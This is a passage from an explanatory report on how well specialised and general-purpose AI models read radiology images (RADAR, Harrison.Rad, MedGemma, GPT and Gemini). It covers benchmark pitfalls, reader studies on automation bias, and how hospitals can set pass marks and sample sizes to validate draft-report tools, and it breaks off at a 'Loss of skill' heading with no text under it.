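The fine-tuned models also look far better than GPT-5, which answered 27.5% of the questions about abnormality correctly. A program that called every image normal would have scored 28%, so GPT-5 was probably giving that answer nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18%, which is lower than it would have scored by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". The grading program searched each reply for the expected "yes" or "no", so some of Gemini's replies may have contained neither. A model can gain many points on a test like this by learning to answer in the expected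 form, without getting any better at reading scans.

Another limitation is that the test images came from the same collection as the training images and had the same kinds of labels and questions. Models that had not been fine-tuned did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions without the images, so the wording alone was little help to them. But a model trained on millions of these questions might learn patterns in the wording that predict the answers, as Asadi and colleagues' text-only model did with chest X-ray questions. Testing the fine-tuned models without images would show whether they rely on such patterns.

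The gain can disappear on images from other hospitals. After both stages of training, Berger and colleagues' MedGemma 4B scored slightly lower than before on the Stanford X-rays and the same on the NIH ones. Their training set was small and they froze the vision encoder, so fine-tuning may still be able to carry over to other hospitals, but a developer can't assume it will.

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) adds a control to the before-and-after design. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 medical questions and compared it with the original model under the same conditions. They also trained one version on the same answers plus boxes marking the correct locations in the image, and another with the boxes shuffled. If these two versions improve equally, the model has learned nothing from the locations.

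### RADAR and 146 findings on abdominal CT

RADAR, the abdominal CT model from DAMO Academy, provides better evidence that specialised training can work at other hospitals. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports four kinds of test:

| Patients | What RADAR looked for | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 39,160 internal examinations | 146 findings | 0.913 on average |
| Past patients at eight outside hospitals | 68 to 136 findings per hospital | about 0.895 on average |
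| 27,267 emergency CTs | 17 acute abdominal conditions | 0.904 on average |
| Two groups with diagnoses confirmed by pathology | Liver, pancreatic, stomach and colorectal cancer | 0.891 to 0.984 |

The drop at outside hospitals is small, although the averages cover different sets of findings. The cancer results are especially valuable because the correct answers came from pathology. A model trained on radiologists' reports and then tested against such reports can get credit for repeating radiologists' mistakes.

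An average AUC of 0.913 is less impressive for 146 findings than it would be for one, because each scan gives the model 146 chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose that, for a typical finding, the scores of patients with and without it follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.913 would then allow these trade-offs:

| Specificity for each finding | Sensitivity for each finding | False alarms per scan |
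|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | about 25 |
| 95% | 61% | about 7 |
| 99% | 34% | 1 or 2 |

RADAR's real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and it will do better on some findings than on others. A hospital that wants to use RADAR as a detector needs its sensitivity and specificity for each finding at the threshold the hospital would set, which the average AUC doesn't provide.

The reader study provides stronger evidence. RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions each assessed CT scans from 300 patients. RADAR outperformed all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 seniors, while the other three seniors did slightly better than RADAR. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their average reading time fell by 30.7%. In some tests, juniors with RADAR's help had higher sensitivity than seniors, according to 澎湃新闻.

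Anyone who reports more findings will catch more disease, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that radiologists read the scans better. A hospital would also want to know how the number of false alarms changed. Radiologists normally also have the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, as 澎湃新闻 points out, so a comparison based on images alone may underestimate how well they perform.

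Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital that helped develop RADAR, is worried about trainees. She told 新智元 that junior doctors can write reports close to a senior's standard with AI, but fall back to a junior's standard without it. She would have doctors read the scan themselves first, then compare their findings with RADAR's and work out why they missed something. Reading the scan first should help juniors learn, but would probably lose some of the time AI saves.

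NIH reports that Merlin, Stanford's abdominal CT model, also outperformed a range of similar automated tools on tasks from identifying anatomy to predicting disease years in advance.

These results don't show how far RADAR or Merlin is ahead of GPT or Gemini, because the comparisons were with radiologists and other specialised software. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues also caution that most impressive results in this field come from retrospective studies, which use past patients' scans, and performance may well be worse in prospective or multicentre trials. RADAR's results from eight outside hospitals partly address this concern, but those scans also came from past patients.

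### A mock British examination

Mall and colleagues compared a radiology-specific model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, with general-purpose models on a mock version of the short-case examination for the FRCR, the British radiology qualification. The mock examination had 16 sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays. The models had to describe the findings in the X-rays and could earn up to five marks for each, mainly for the diagnosis. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ is the full system, which can also consult its developer's other models.

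| Model | Median score out of 125 | Mean score (95% interval) | Sheets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 86.5 | 74.8 (61.4–87.2) | 10 of 16 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 (52.6–73.5) | 8 of 16 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 71.0 | 60.7 (48.4–72.4) | 8 of 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 44.6 (39.2–50.0) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 36.9 (32.7–40.8) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 23.6 (17.8–29.8) | 0 |
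| MedGemma 27B | 18.0 | 21.7 (15.6–28.4) | 0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 11.0 | 17.7 (11.4–24.6) | 0 |

The pass marks come from the Angoff method. For each case, judges estimate how many marks a candidate who only just deserves to pass would get, and the pass mark is the sum of these estimates. If they expect such a candidate to earn four marks for an obvious fracture, three for a typical pneumonia and two for a subtle tumour, the pass mark for those three cases is 9 out of 15. On the mock examination, the pass marks ranged from 69.3 to 77.3 and averaged 73.2, or about 2.9 marks per case.

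The company estimated these pass marks itself. When its radiologists checked, they set a much lower pass mark of about 50%, or 62.5 marks. Harrison.Rad would presumably have passed more sheets by that standard, but GPT-5.4's average would still be well below it.

The full system passed 62.5% of the sheets, so it can't be relied on to pass. Its scores were also very uneven. The median was 86.5 but the mean was 74.8, so it must have averaged 63 or less on its eight worst sheets.

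Several features of the test favoured Harrison.ai's models:

- The company built the examination, because the real one isn't public. It used cases from outside its training data.
- A language model marked the answers. It may have preferred answers in the style of a radiology report, which Harrison.Rad has learned to write.
- GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could write only 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, whereas Harrison.Rad 1.5 could write 300. One of the full system's chest X-ray reports runs to more than 100 words, so this limit would have cut it short.
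- Gemini 3 Flash did use reasoning, but it had a limit of 512 tokens. If the limit included its reasoning, there may have been little room left for the answer.

Claude's score is therefore nearly useless as a measure of what the model can do, but GPT-5.4's is more informative. On the 679 radiology cases described earlier, going from minimal to medium reasoning raised GPT-5's score by about 16%. A similar gain would take GPT-5.4 from 44 to about 51, still far behind Harrison.Rad 1.5's 73.5. This is only a rough estimate because the tests are so different, but the lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain most of the gap. GPT-5.4 now has successors, which may do better.

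Another weakness of the new format is that every X-ray is abnormal, so a model can't lose marks by finding disease in a healthy patient. The older format, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025, had 30 X-rays per sheet, about half of them normal, and candidates needed 54 marks out of 60 to pass. On 70 mock sheets in that format, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 17 and the full system only 11. Mall and colleagues attribute the full system's lower pass rate to its long, detailed answers, which lost it marks on normal X-rays. So the version that scored best on abnormal cases did worse than the other when normal cases were included, as they would be in a hospital.

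Harrison.ai reported that its earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, scored 51.4 out of 60 on the older format, while every other model the company tested scored below 30. Despite this large lead, Harrison.Rad 1 fell short of the pass mark of 54. It passed seven of the 70 mock sheets.

On closed questions, the lead over GPT-5.4 is much smaller and sometimes disappears:

| Closed questions | Number | Harrison.Rad 1.5 | GPT-5.4 |
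|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 12,103 | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| Bones and joints | 3,768 | 88.8% | 76.6% |
| Abdomen | 143 | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| Left or right | 534 | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| Normal or abnormal | 1,053 | 82.8% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4's lead on the abdomen could be due to chance, since there were only 143 questions. Harrison.Rad 1.5 is 12 points ahead both on bones and joints and on telling normal from abnormal, where the samples are much larger. Chest X-rays are the most common kind in public datasets, so general-purpose models may have seen many more of them than X-rays of wrists and knees. That could explain why radiology training adds so little on closed questions about the chest.

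The full system sometimes scores lower than Harrison.Rad 1.5. On the company's own set of 16,558 questions about many body parts, asked as multi-turn conversations, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 66.6% and the full system scored 46.6%. On mammograms, the full system scored higher, 77.8% to 64.9%. A buyer needs to know which version earned each score in a sales presentation and which version is for sale.

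### What outside radiologists thought of the reports

Only the reports of Harrison.ai's earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, have been independently evaluated. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and the American College of Radiology ran the Healthcare AI Challenge at the college's 2025 annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*, 113 radiologists made 2,840 evaluations of 117 reports without knowing who or what had written them. Mall and colleagues report that the radiologists judged Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations and other radiologists' reports in 79.6%.

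If radiologists reject a fifth of their colleagues' reports, 100% acceptance isn't a realistic target, and the model is about 14 points short of the human standard. For a department that uses the model's drafts, though, the 35% that radiologists rejected may matter more than that gap, because someone has to notice and correct the problem in each one.

The other independent study appeared in the American Journal of Roentgenology in 2026. Radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared chest X-ray interpretations from four models. Each reader chose Harrison.Rad 1 more often than any other model, in 39.2% to 66.5% of cases. With four models, an even split would be 25%. Mall and colleagues summarise the results:

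| Model | Kind | Answers with invented findings |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | Radiology-specific | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | General-purpose | 10.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | Specialised in chest X-ray reports | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | Agent for chest X-rays | 53.8% |

Harrison.Rad 1 invented findings about half as often as Gemini 2.5, but the other two specialised systems invented them much more often than Gemini. Building a system for chest X-rays therefore does not guarantee accuracy. Yet readers chose Gemini least often, in only 5.7% to 9.4% of cases, so they must have considered more than invented findings, perhaps missed findings or the style of the report.

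### Missed lung nodules

A test of six models on lung nodules had much worse results. Researchers at Kobe University used 247 chest X-rays, of which 154 showed a single CT-confirmed nodule. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes the study, which appeared in the American Journal of Roentgenology in August 2026. The researchers prompted five of the models to write a concise report, without mentioning nodules, and gave the sixth no text. Two radiologists then judged whether each report described a nodule.

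| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one (sensitivity) | Reported a nodule when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity for nodules, but it reported them slightly more often in patients without one than in patients with one, so there is no sign that it could detect them. Only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often in the patients who had them. Neither produced any false positives, which suggests that the few nodules they reported were real detections.

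Low resolution can't fully explain the misses. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across, so on an X-ray 40 cm wide, a nodule of that size would span about 39 pixels of the 896-pixel-wide image that MedGemma receives, or nearly three patches. It may be faint or partly hidden by a rib, but it is large enough to appear in the image.

The prompt is a more likely cause of the missed nodules. A model asked to write a report tends to produce the sentences that such reports usually contain, and most chest X-ray reports mention no nodule. The researchers suggest that future studies test whether a more specific prompt would help. But such a prompt might only replace missed nodules with false alarms. When researchers asked MedGemma 4B directly about bone tumours, it detected most of them but also reported tumours in nearly half of the normal bones.

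The study used one small dataset and didn't compare the models with radiologists or a dedicated nodule detector. The models were fairly small and didn't include Harrison.Rad or a leading general-purpose model. But the test closely resembles report drafting, where nobody tells the model which disease to look for. MedGemma left out 95% of the nodules, and a radiologist working from its drafts would have had to find them unaided.

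### Why some specialised models fail

MedGemma 27B scored a median of 18 out of 125 on the mock examination. Its training may partly explain the low score. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the MedGemma models were trained on chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, whereas the examination also covers limbs, spine, pelvis and abdomen. But about 56% of the cases were chest X-rays, worth roughly 70 marks. Even if MedGemma had earned all its marks on those cases, it would have got only about a quarter of the marks available for them.

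The task probably mattered more. When the models wrote full reports on chest X-rays, and a language model graded them, MedGemma 27B scored 60.6% and Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 68.9%. The gap was about eight points, compared with more than 50 marks on the examination. MedGemma 27B sometimes gives very short answers. For an X-ray of a compression fracture at the top of the upper arm bone, its whole answer was "Cannot be determined from this image", which would score few marks on a test that rewards description and diagnosis. On the company's multi-turn questions it scored only 15.3%, which Mall and colleagues think is because it hadn't trained on such conversations. It did almost as badly on chest X-rays (17.4%) as on bones and joints (15.7%) on these questions, so the body part made little difference.

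Across these studies, specialised training helps most when the test resembles the training. Butsanets and colleagues tested their three fine-tuned models on the same kind of labels used to train them. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was trained on conversations about X-rays of many body parts, and the company tested it on the same kind of task. RADAR also has a well-defined task. It compares each organ on contrast-enhanced abdominal CT with phrases that describe the presence or absence of a disease, and marks suspicious areas on a heat map. It doesn't have to select which findings to report, which is where the models in the nodule study failed.

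The amount of data matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was trained on many times more radiology images than Google used to tune the first MedGemma's vision encoder, but its developer also controlled the kind of data, the training method and the test. The developer's newer model passed no more short-case sheets than its predecessor, so better data and training don't always produce a visible gain.

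Evidence conflicts on whether earlier training on medical images helps. Butsanets and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision did worse with MedSigLIP, a vision encoder that Google had trained on medical images, than with the ordinary encoder. *Pillar-0* (2025), by contrast, describes a foundation model for radiology that reached an AUC above 0.95 for brain haemorrhage with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model used. It also predicted patients' long-term risk of lung cancer better than Sybil, the previous best model, in data from two outside hospitals.

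Both results can be true. Nearly all the images Google used to tune MedGemma's encoder were of microscope slides, which may help little with CT and MRI. A model fine-tuned on 750,000 images may also learn everything it needs regardless of its earlier training, while a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans would benefit much more from a model that already had relevant training. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own small dataset should therefore compare several starting models on that dataset, including one trained on radiology.

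A weak base model seems to explain less of the gap. Butsanets and colleagues' three models started with different strengths and weaknesses, but all reached 86% to 88% on detecting abnormalities. Harrison.Rad 1, released in 2024, outscored the much newer GPT-5.4 on the mock examination. A stronger base model may still help with tasks outside the fine-tuning data, such as combining a scan with a complicated medical history, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

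Another plausible advantage of RADAR and Merlin is that they read whole scans instead of selected slices. To measure how much this helps, researchers would have to train two versions of a model on the same patients, one on whole scans and one on single slices, and test both on the same new patients. RADAR's code and weights are public, so other groups could at least test whether the existing model is as accurate on their own scans as it was on scans from the hospitals its developers chose.

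## Testing whether a fine-tuned model is ready for clinical use

A hospital testing whether a fine-tuned model is good enough for patients should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a developer can nearly always find some test on which fine-tuning helped. Someone who sets them afterwards may choose the threshold that happened to work best, or exclude the hospital with the worst scores on the grounds that its X-rays were poor quality. Regulators ask for a fixed protocol for the same reason.

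A model's role determines the scores it must reach to pass. In this example, a fine-tuned model drafts reports on adults' chest X-rays, and a radiologist corrects and signs every report.

### Pass marks for chest X-ray drafts

The share of a model's draft reports that radiologists find acceptable depends heavily on how strict the radiologists are. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), an unfunded study of 478 emergency patients, three thoracic radiologists accepted 74.3% of radiologists' reports and between 41.1% and 84.5% of the reports from five AI models. Under a stricter criterion, acceptance fell to 43.5% for radiologists' reports and 58.2% for the best model's. Radiologists' reports would have failed a fixed pass mark of 80% under both criteria. A better test would have the same graders mark drafts and radiologists' reports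 without knowing which is which, and require the drafts to do about as well.

Acceptability also hides the kind of error. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, gives more useful figures from a large study of chest X-ray drafts. Graders noted a false finding in 11.3% of their evaluations of AI drafts and 9.7% of those of radiologists' reports. They noted a missed finding in 18.5% and 17.8%. (The count that the review prints beside the 11.3% doesn't match it, so that figure may be wrong.)

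The table uses the radiologists' two error rates as pass marks. The other numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for each urgent finding | 95% interval entirely above 90% | Illustrative |
| Drafts with a false finding | At most 9.7% | Radiologists' rate in the review |
| Drafts with a missed finding | At most 17.8% | Radiologists' rate in the review |
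| Normal X-rays with a correct normal draft | At least 95% | Illustrative |
| Calibration | Of findings given 90% confidence, 85% to 95% are real | Illustrative |
| X-rays referred to a radiologist without a draft | At most 15% | Illustrative |
| Each hospital, scanner type and patient group | Sensitivity at most 5 points below the overall figure | Illustrative |
| Tasks the base model did well | At most 2 points lost on each | Illustrative |

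The first pass mark is stricter than the 80% that one pneumothorax triage product had to meet for US clearance. The hospital also has to decide which findings are urgent. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen as critical, and five other findings, including nodules and fluid around the lungs, as urgent. The system's ten findings don't include catheters, so radiologists had to add those by hand. A draft that calls an X-ray normal when a feeding tube is in the lung would be dangerous, so the list of urgent findings for a drafting model should include misplaced tubes.

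Test results need to be reported separately for each urgent finding because a model can be good at detecting one and poor at detecting another. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.92 for pneumothorax from their fine-tuned model, Janus-Pro-CXR, but acknowledge that it needs to improve on fractures.

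The referral limit stops a model from passing the other tests by declining every difficult X-ray. The hospital should also report what the declined X-rays showed. If they include most of the faint pneumothoraces, the model's sensitivity was measured mainly on the obvious ones.

Normal scans need particular care because radiologists save the most time on them. When Sridharan and colleagues gave eight radiologists software that suggested findings for the report, the median reporting time for X-rays that the software classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading time only on scans it classed as normal. Radiologists may therefore spend very little time on an X-ray that a draft report wrongly describes as normal.

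For the last requirement, the hospital needs to test only the skills the product uses, such as comparing an X-ray with an earlier one or telling left from right. If the product only drafts reports, it doesn't matter whether the model has become worse at summarising research papers.

### How many cases are enough

If a model finds 90 of 100 pneumothoraces, the 95% confidence interval around its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, so the test only supports a claim of at least about 83%. Testing more cases narrows the interval, but slowly. The last column of this table assumes that 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax.

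| Pneumothoraces in the test | Lower end if the model finds 90% | Lower end if it finds 95% | Consecutive X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 76% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 83% | 89% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 85% | 91% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 87% | 92% | 20,000 |

If the test includes 200 pneumothoraces, the model has to find at least 189 to keep the whole confidence interval above 90%. A model with a true sensitivity of 95% would find 190 on average, so it would fail by chance about three times in ten. With 400 pneumothoraces, it would have to find at least 372 and would fail about once in thirty. A developer who expects a sensitivity of 95% should therefore collect about 400 cases of each urgent finding.

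Some urgent findings are too rare for developers to collect enough cases by waiting for them. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues screened 97,651 X-rays at a US hospital group and found 33 with an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. At that rate, finding 400 cases would take about 1.2 million X-rays. Developers therefore have to search hospital archives for positive cases. They also need a separate set of consecutive patients to measure how often the model reports false findings in ordinary work.

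Finding no dangerous misses in a test only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If reviewers check 300 drafts and find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 drafts in a row would contain no dangerous miss. With no misses in n drafts, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts without a miss.

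That limit applies to all drafts taken together, and the model could miss a particular disease much more often. If the 300 X-rays included only six pneumothoraces and the model found them all, it could still be missing up to 39% of pneumothoraces in general.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, three radiologists gave 1,434 ratings to each set of reports, but the ratings cover only 478 patients. The second and third ratings make the grade for each X-ray more reliable, but they don't measure how the model would do on two more patients.

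### How much worse is still acceptable

If drafts save time, a hospital may only need the signed reports to be as good as before. No study can prove that two error rates are identical, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the error rate that they would accept. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase is below that margin.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and 5.0% of reports contain an important error without drafts and 5.2% with them:

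| Reports in each group | Errors without drafts | Errors with drafts | 95% interval for the increase | Below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 52 | −1.7 to +2.1 points | No |
| 10,000 | 500 | 520 | −0.4 to +0.8 points | Yes |

Neither study finds a statistically significant difference, but only the larger one rules out an increase of a full point. A small study may find no significant difference only because it had too few cases to detect one.

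Even a small margin can allow a lot of harm. Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where Sridharan and colleagues did their study, reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year. A margin of one percentage point there would allow about 1,450 more reports a year with an important error. A hospital with a long backlog might accept some increase if patients got their results days sooner, but one that already reports on the same day has much less reason to. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of reports needed to test the model.

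### Past cases from other hospitals

External validation comes first because it costs little and can't harm anyone. The developer freezes the model, its prompt and its thresholds, then tests it on past cases from hospitals that supplied no training data. To see what fine-tuning added, the developer should also run the base model on the same cases with the same prompt, then repeat part of the test with each X-ray replaced by another patient's.

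Testing a model on X-rays from many hospitals isn't an external test if the model was trained on X-rays from the same hospitals. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Janus-Pro-CXR on 11,156 X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals and tested it on another 1,240 set aside at random from the same collection. On 300 of these, radiologists gave the base model's reports an average of 1.57 out of 5 and the fine-tuned model's 3.22. That is a large gain, but the fine-tuned model had already learned the reporting style of those hospitals.

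The correct answers used to test a model should come from something more reliable than another reading of the same X-ray. Most of the patients in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* had a chest CT on the same day, which can reveal a nodule that the model and the radiologist both missed on the X-ray. The drawback is that patients who get a CT tend to be sicker than those who don't.

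A threshold that works at one site may be wrong for another. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model trained on 18,471 prostate scans and tested on two groups of men in screening programmes. With a threshold set for high specificity, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did in the first group, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the second group, it found a similar number of cancers to radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. Its AUC was higher in the first group (0.89) than in the second (0.84), even though it increased unnecessary biopsies there. A hospital should test the model on its own patients at the exact threshold it plans to use.

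### Silent running

In a silent run, the model processes every new scan as it arrives, but the radiologists don't see the output. This tests the connections between computer systems as well as the model, and it includes the crooked, blurred and unusual images that researchers tend to leave out of a test set.

The 97,651 X-rays came from a silent run of this kind. Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals, had built its own drafting model, and from February to April 2024 a program searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. It flagged 78 X-rays, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. It caught 24 of the 33 urgent cases, a sensitivity of 73% (95% interval about 56% to 85%). That would fail the 90% requirement, although radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

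The run also flagged six patients who didn't meet the program's criteria, because details such as their location and earlier scan results had reached the records system too late. Tests on stored images could not have found this fault.

Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department had already sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and had to call the patient back six hours later. A silent run can detect an emergency that nobody is acting on. Before the run starts, the hospital should decide who will check such cases and how quickly.

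### Radiologists with right and wrong drafts

The next stage is a reader study. Readings with and without drafts should be several weeks apart and in random order, and some should start from an empty template, since a template alone can save time. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a template filled in by AI saved 63 seconds per X-ray compared with free text, but an empty one saved 51, so the AI accounted for only 12 seconds of the saving. Accuracy rose from 77% with free text to 82% with the AI's help, almost entirely because of the AI, and novices improved most.

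The study must include drafts with errors, because if every draft were correct, a radiologist who signed them all without checking would appear to perform very well. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. This is encouraging, but a study of only three radiologists can't rule out a moderate increase in those errors.

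Experiments on mammograms have found much stronger effects. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
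|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions didn't come from AI, although the radiologists believed they did, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The figures therefore don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

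In a more recent experiment, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these mammograms slightly less thoroughly. On the 14 mammograms that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not lead them to recall more healthy women.

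This supports the suspicion that omissions are more dangerous than invented findings, but the size of the effect is uncertain because it was a pilot study in which the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Suppose software finds 900 of 1,000 cancers. If the study's rates held, readers would find 71 of the other 100 on their own but only 39 with the software, so they would miss 32 more by relying on it. To break even, the software would have to help readers find at least 32 more of the 900 than they would alone.

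Text can also mislead doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees chose the right management for 84.0% of breast cases when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was correct, but 67.3% when researchers had made the estimate wrong. Trainees early in their residency were least accurate with the wrong estimates, while advanced trainees' accuracy was stable.

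A reader study of model-drafted reports should give the accuracy of the signed reports separately for correct drafts, drafts that omit a finding and drafts that invent one. It should include trainees if they will use the product.

### What draft reports have achieved so far

A product can pass a reader study and still fail to help in daily work, where radiologists are interrupted and know that their reports count. When researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested an Aidoc triage tool on nearly 10,000 head CTs, radiologists became less accurate at detecting bleeding, and reports on patients with bleeding took longer, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective study in which four commercial chest X-ray tools made some radiologists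 faster but not more accurate, and increased false positives.

Those tools only alert radiologists or mark findings. Evidence on draft reports is newer, and most of it comes from the models' developers.

| Drafting model | Who reported the result | Design | Change in reporting time | Quality of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai | The company | Pilot reader study | −49% | See below |
| First Read | Its maker, Aidoc | Blinded review of over 20,000 reports | Not the subject of the study | Fewer important discrepancies |
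| Northwestern's own model | Its developers, who have applied for patents | Live use, before and after | −15.5% | No difference found in 800 reports |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | Its academic developers | Randomised, 20 junior radiologists | −18.3% | 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.12 |

The 95% interval around Harrison.ai's 49% runs from 43% to 54%. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* also reports a separate internal test on 14 types of finding that call for action. On average, the draft included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist missed when working alone. The test doesn't measure whether the radiologist would notice and believe those findings in the draft. The 63% also excludes abnormalities that the draft omits but the radiologist would have found alone. Given the mammography results, the rate of those omissions matters just as much.

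Aidoc's evidence for First Read concerns signed reports, which are what patients receive. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed reports without knowing which ones had started from a First Read draft. Discrepancies that were probably clinically important occurred in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports with the software and 4.8% without it. For CT, the rates were 2.4% and 4.4%. These are worthwhile gains if the software caused them, but the results are preliminary. Unless the study assigned drafts at random, the radiologists who used First Read may have been better already, or their scans may have been easier.

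Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without them. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists without drafts didn't get faster over the same period, so a general change at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers found no difference in accuracy, but they compared only 400 reports of each kind, too few to rule out a small increase in errors.

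The Janus-Pro-CXR study is the only randomised one of the four. Bai and colleagues assigned ten junior radiologists to work with the model's drafts and ten to work without them. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one radiologist from each group reported the X-rays, and a senior radiologist then corrected both reports. Drafts cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds. When five experts compared the two reports for each patient, most preferred the one written with a draft in 54.3% of cases.

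The study randomised only 20 people, so the two groups could have differed by chance. The analysis treated the 296 pairs of reports as independent results, but if the ten radiologists with drafts happened to be quicker writers, their speed would affect all the pairs. The study also excluded patients who had an earlier X-ray for comparison, so it did not test whether the drafts would make errors in such comparisons.

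Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1% of the same patients. This difference deserves more attention than the time saved. Bai and colleagues suggest that drafts gave juniors the confidence to make a definite diagnosis from a vague observation. But the two groups disagreed about at least 48 patients, so one group was wrong about each. The drafts may have helped radiologists catch many cases of pneumonia, or they may have led to false diagnoses, in which case dozens of patients might have received unnecessary antibiotics. The study used radiologists' final reports as its standard, which can't settle this as well as CT or follow-up could.

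The two studies with real patients found much smaller time savings than Harrison.ai's pilot, but the setting may not fully explain the difference. In the Singapore study, median reporting time fell by 73% in a working hospital where radiologists used software that let them accept or reject suggested findings instead of editing free text. They rejected at least one suggestion in 46.7% of cases and added a finding in only 3.1%. Nobody checked whether the faster reports were as accurate.

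A better trial would randomise thousands of X-rays so that each radiologist gets drafts for only some of them. Blinded reviewers would then count important errors in the signed reports, checking the reports against CT or the patient's later course where possible. A team with no stake in the model should run the trial.

### Loss of skill

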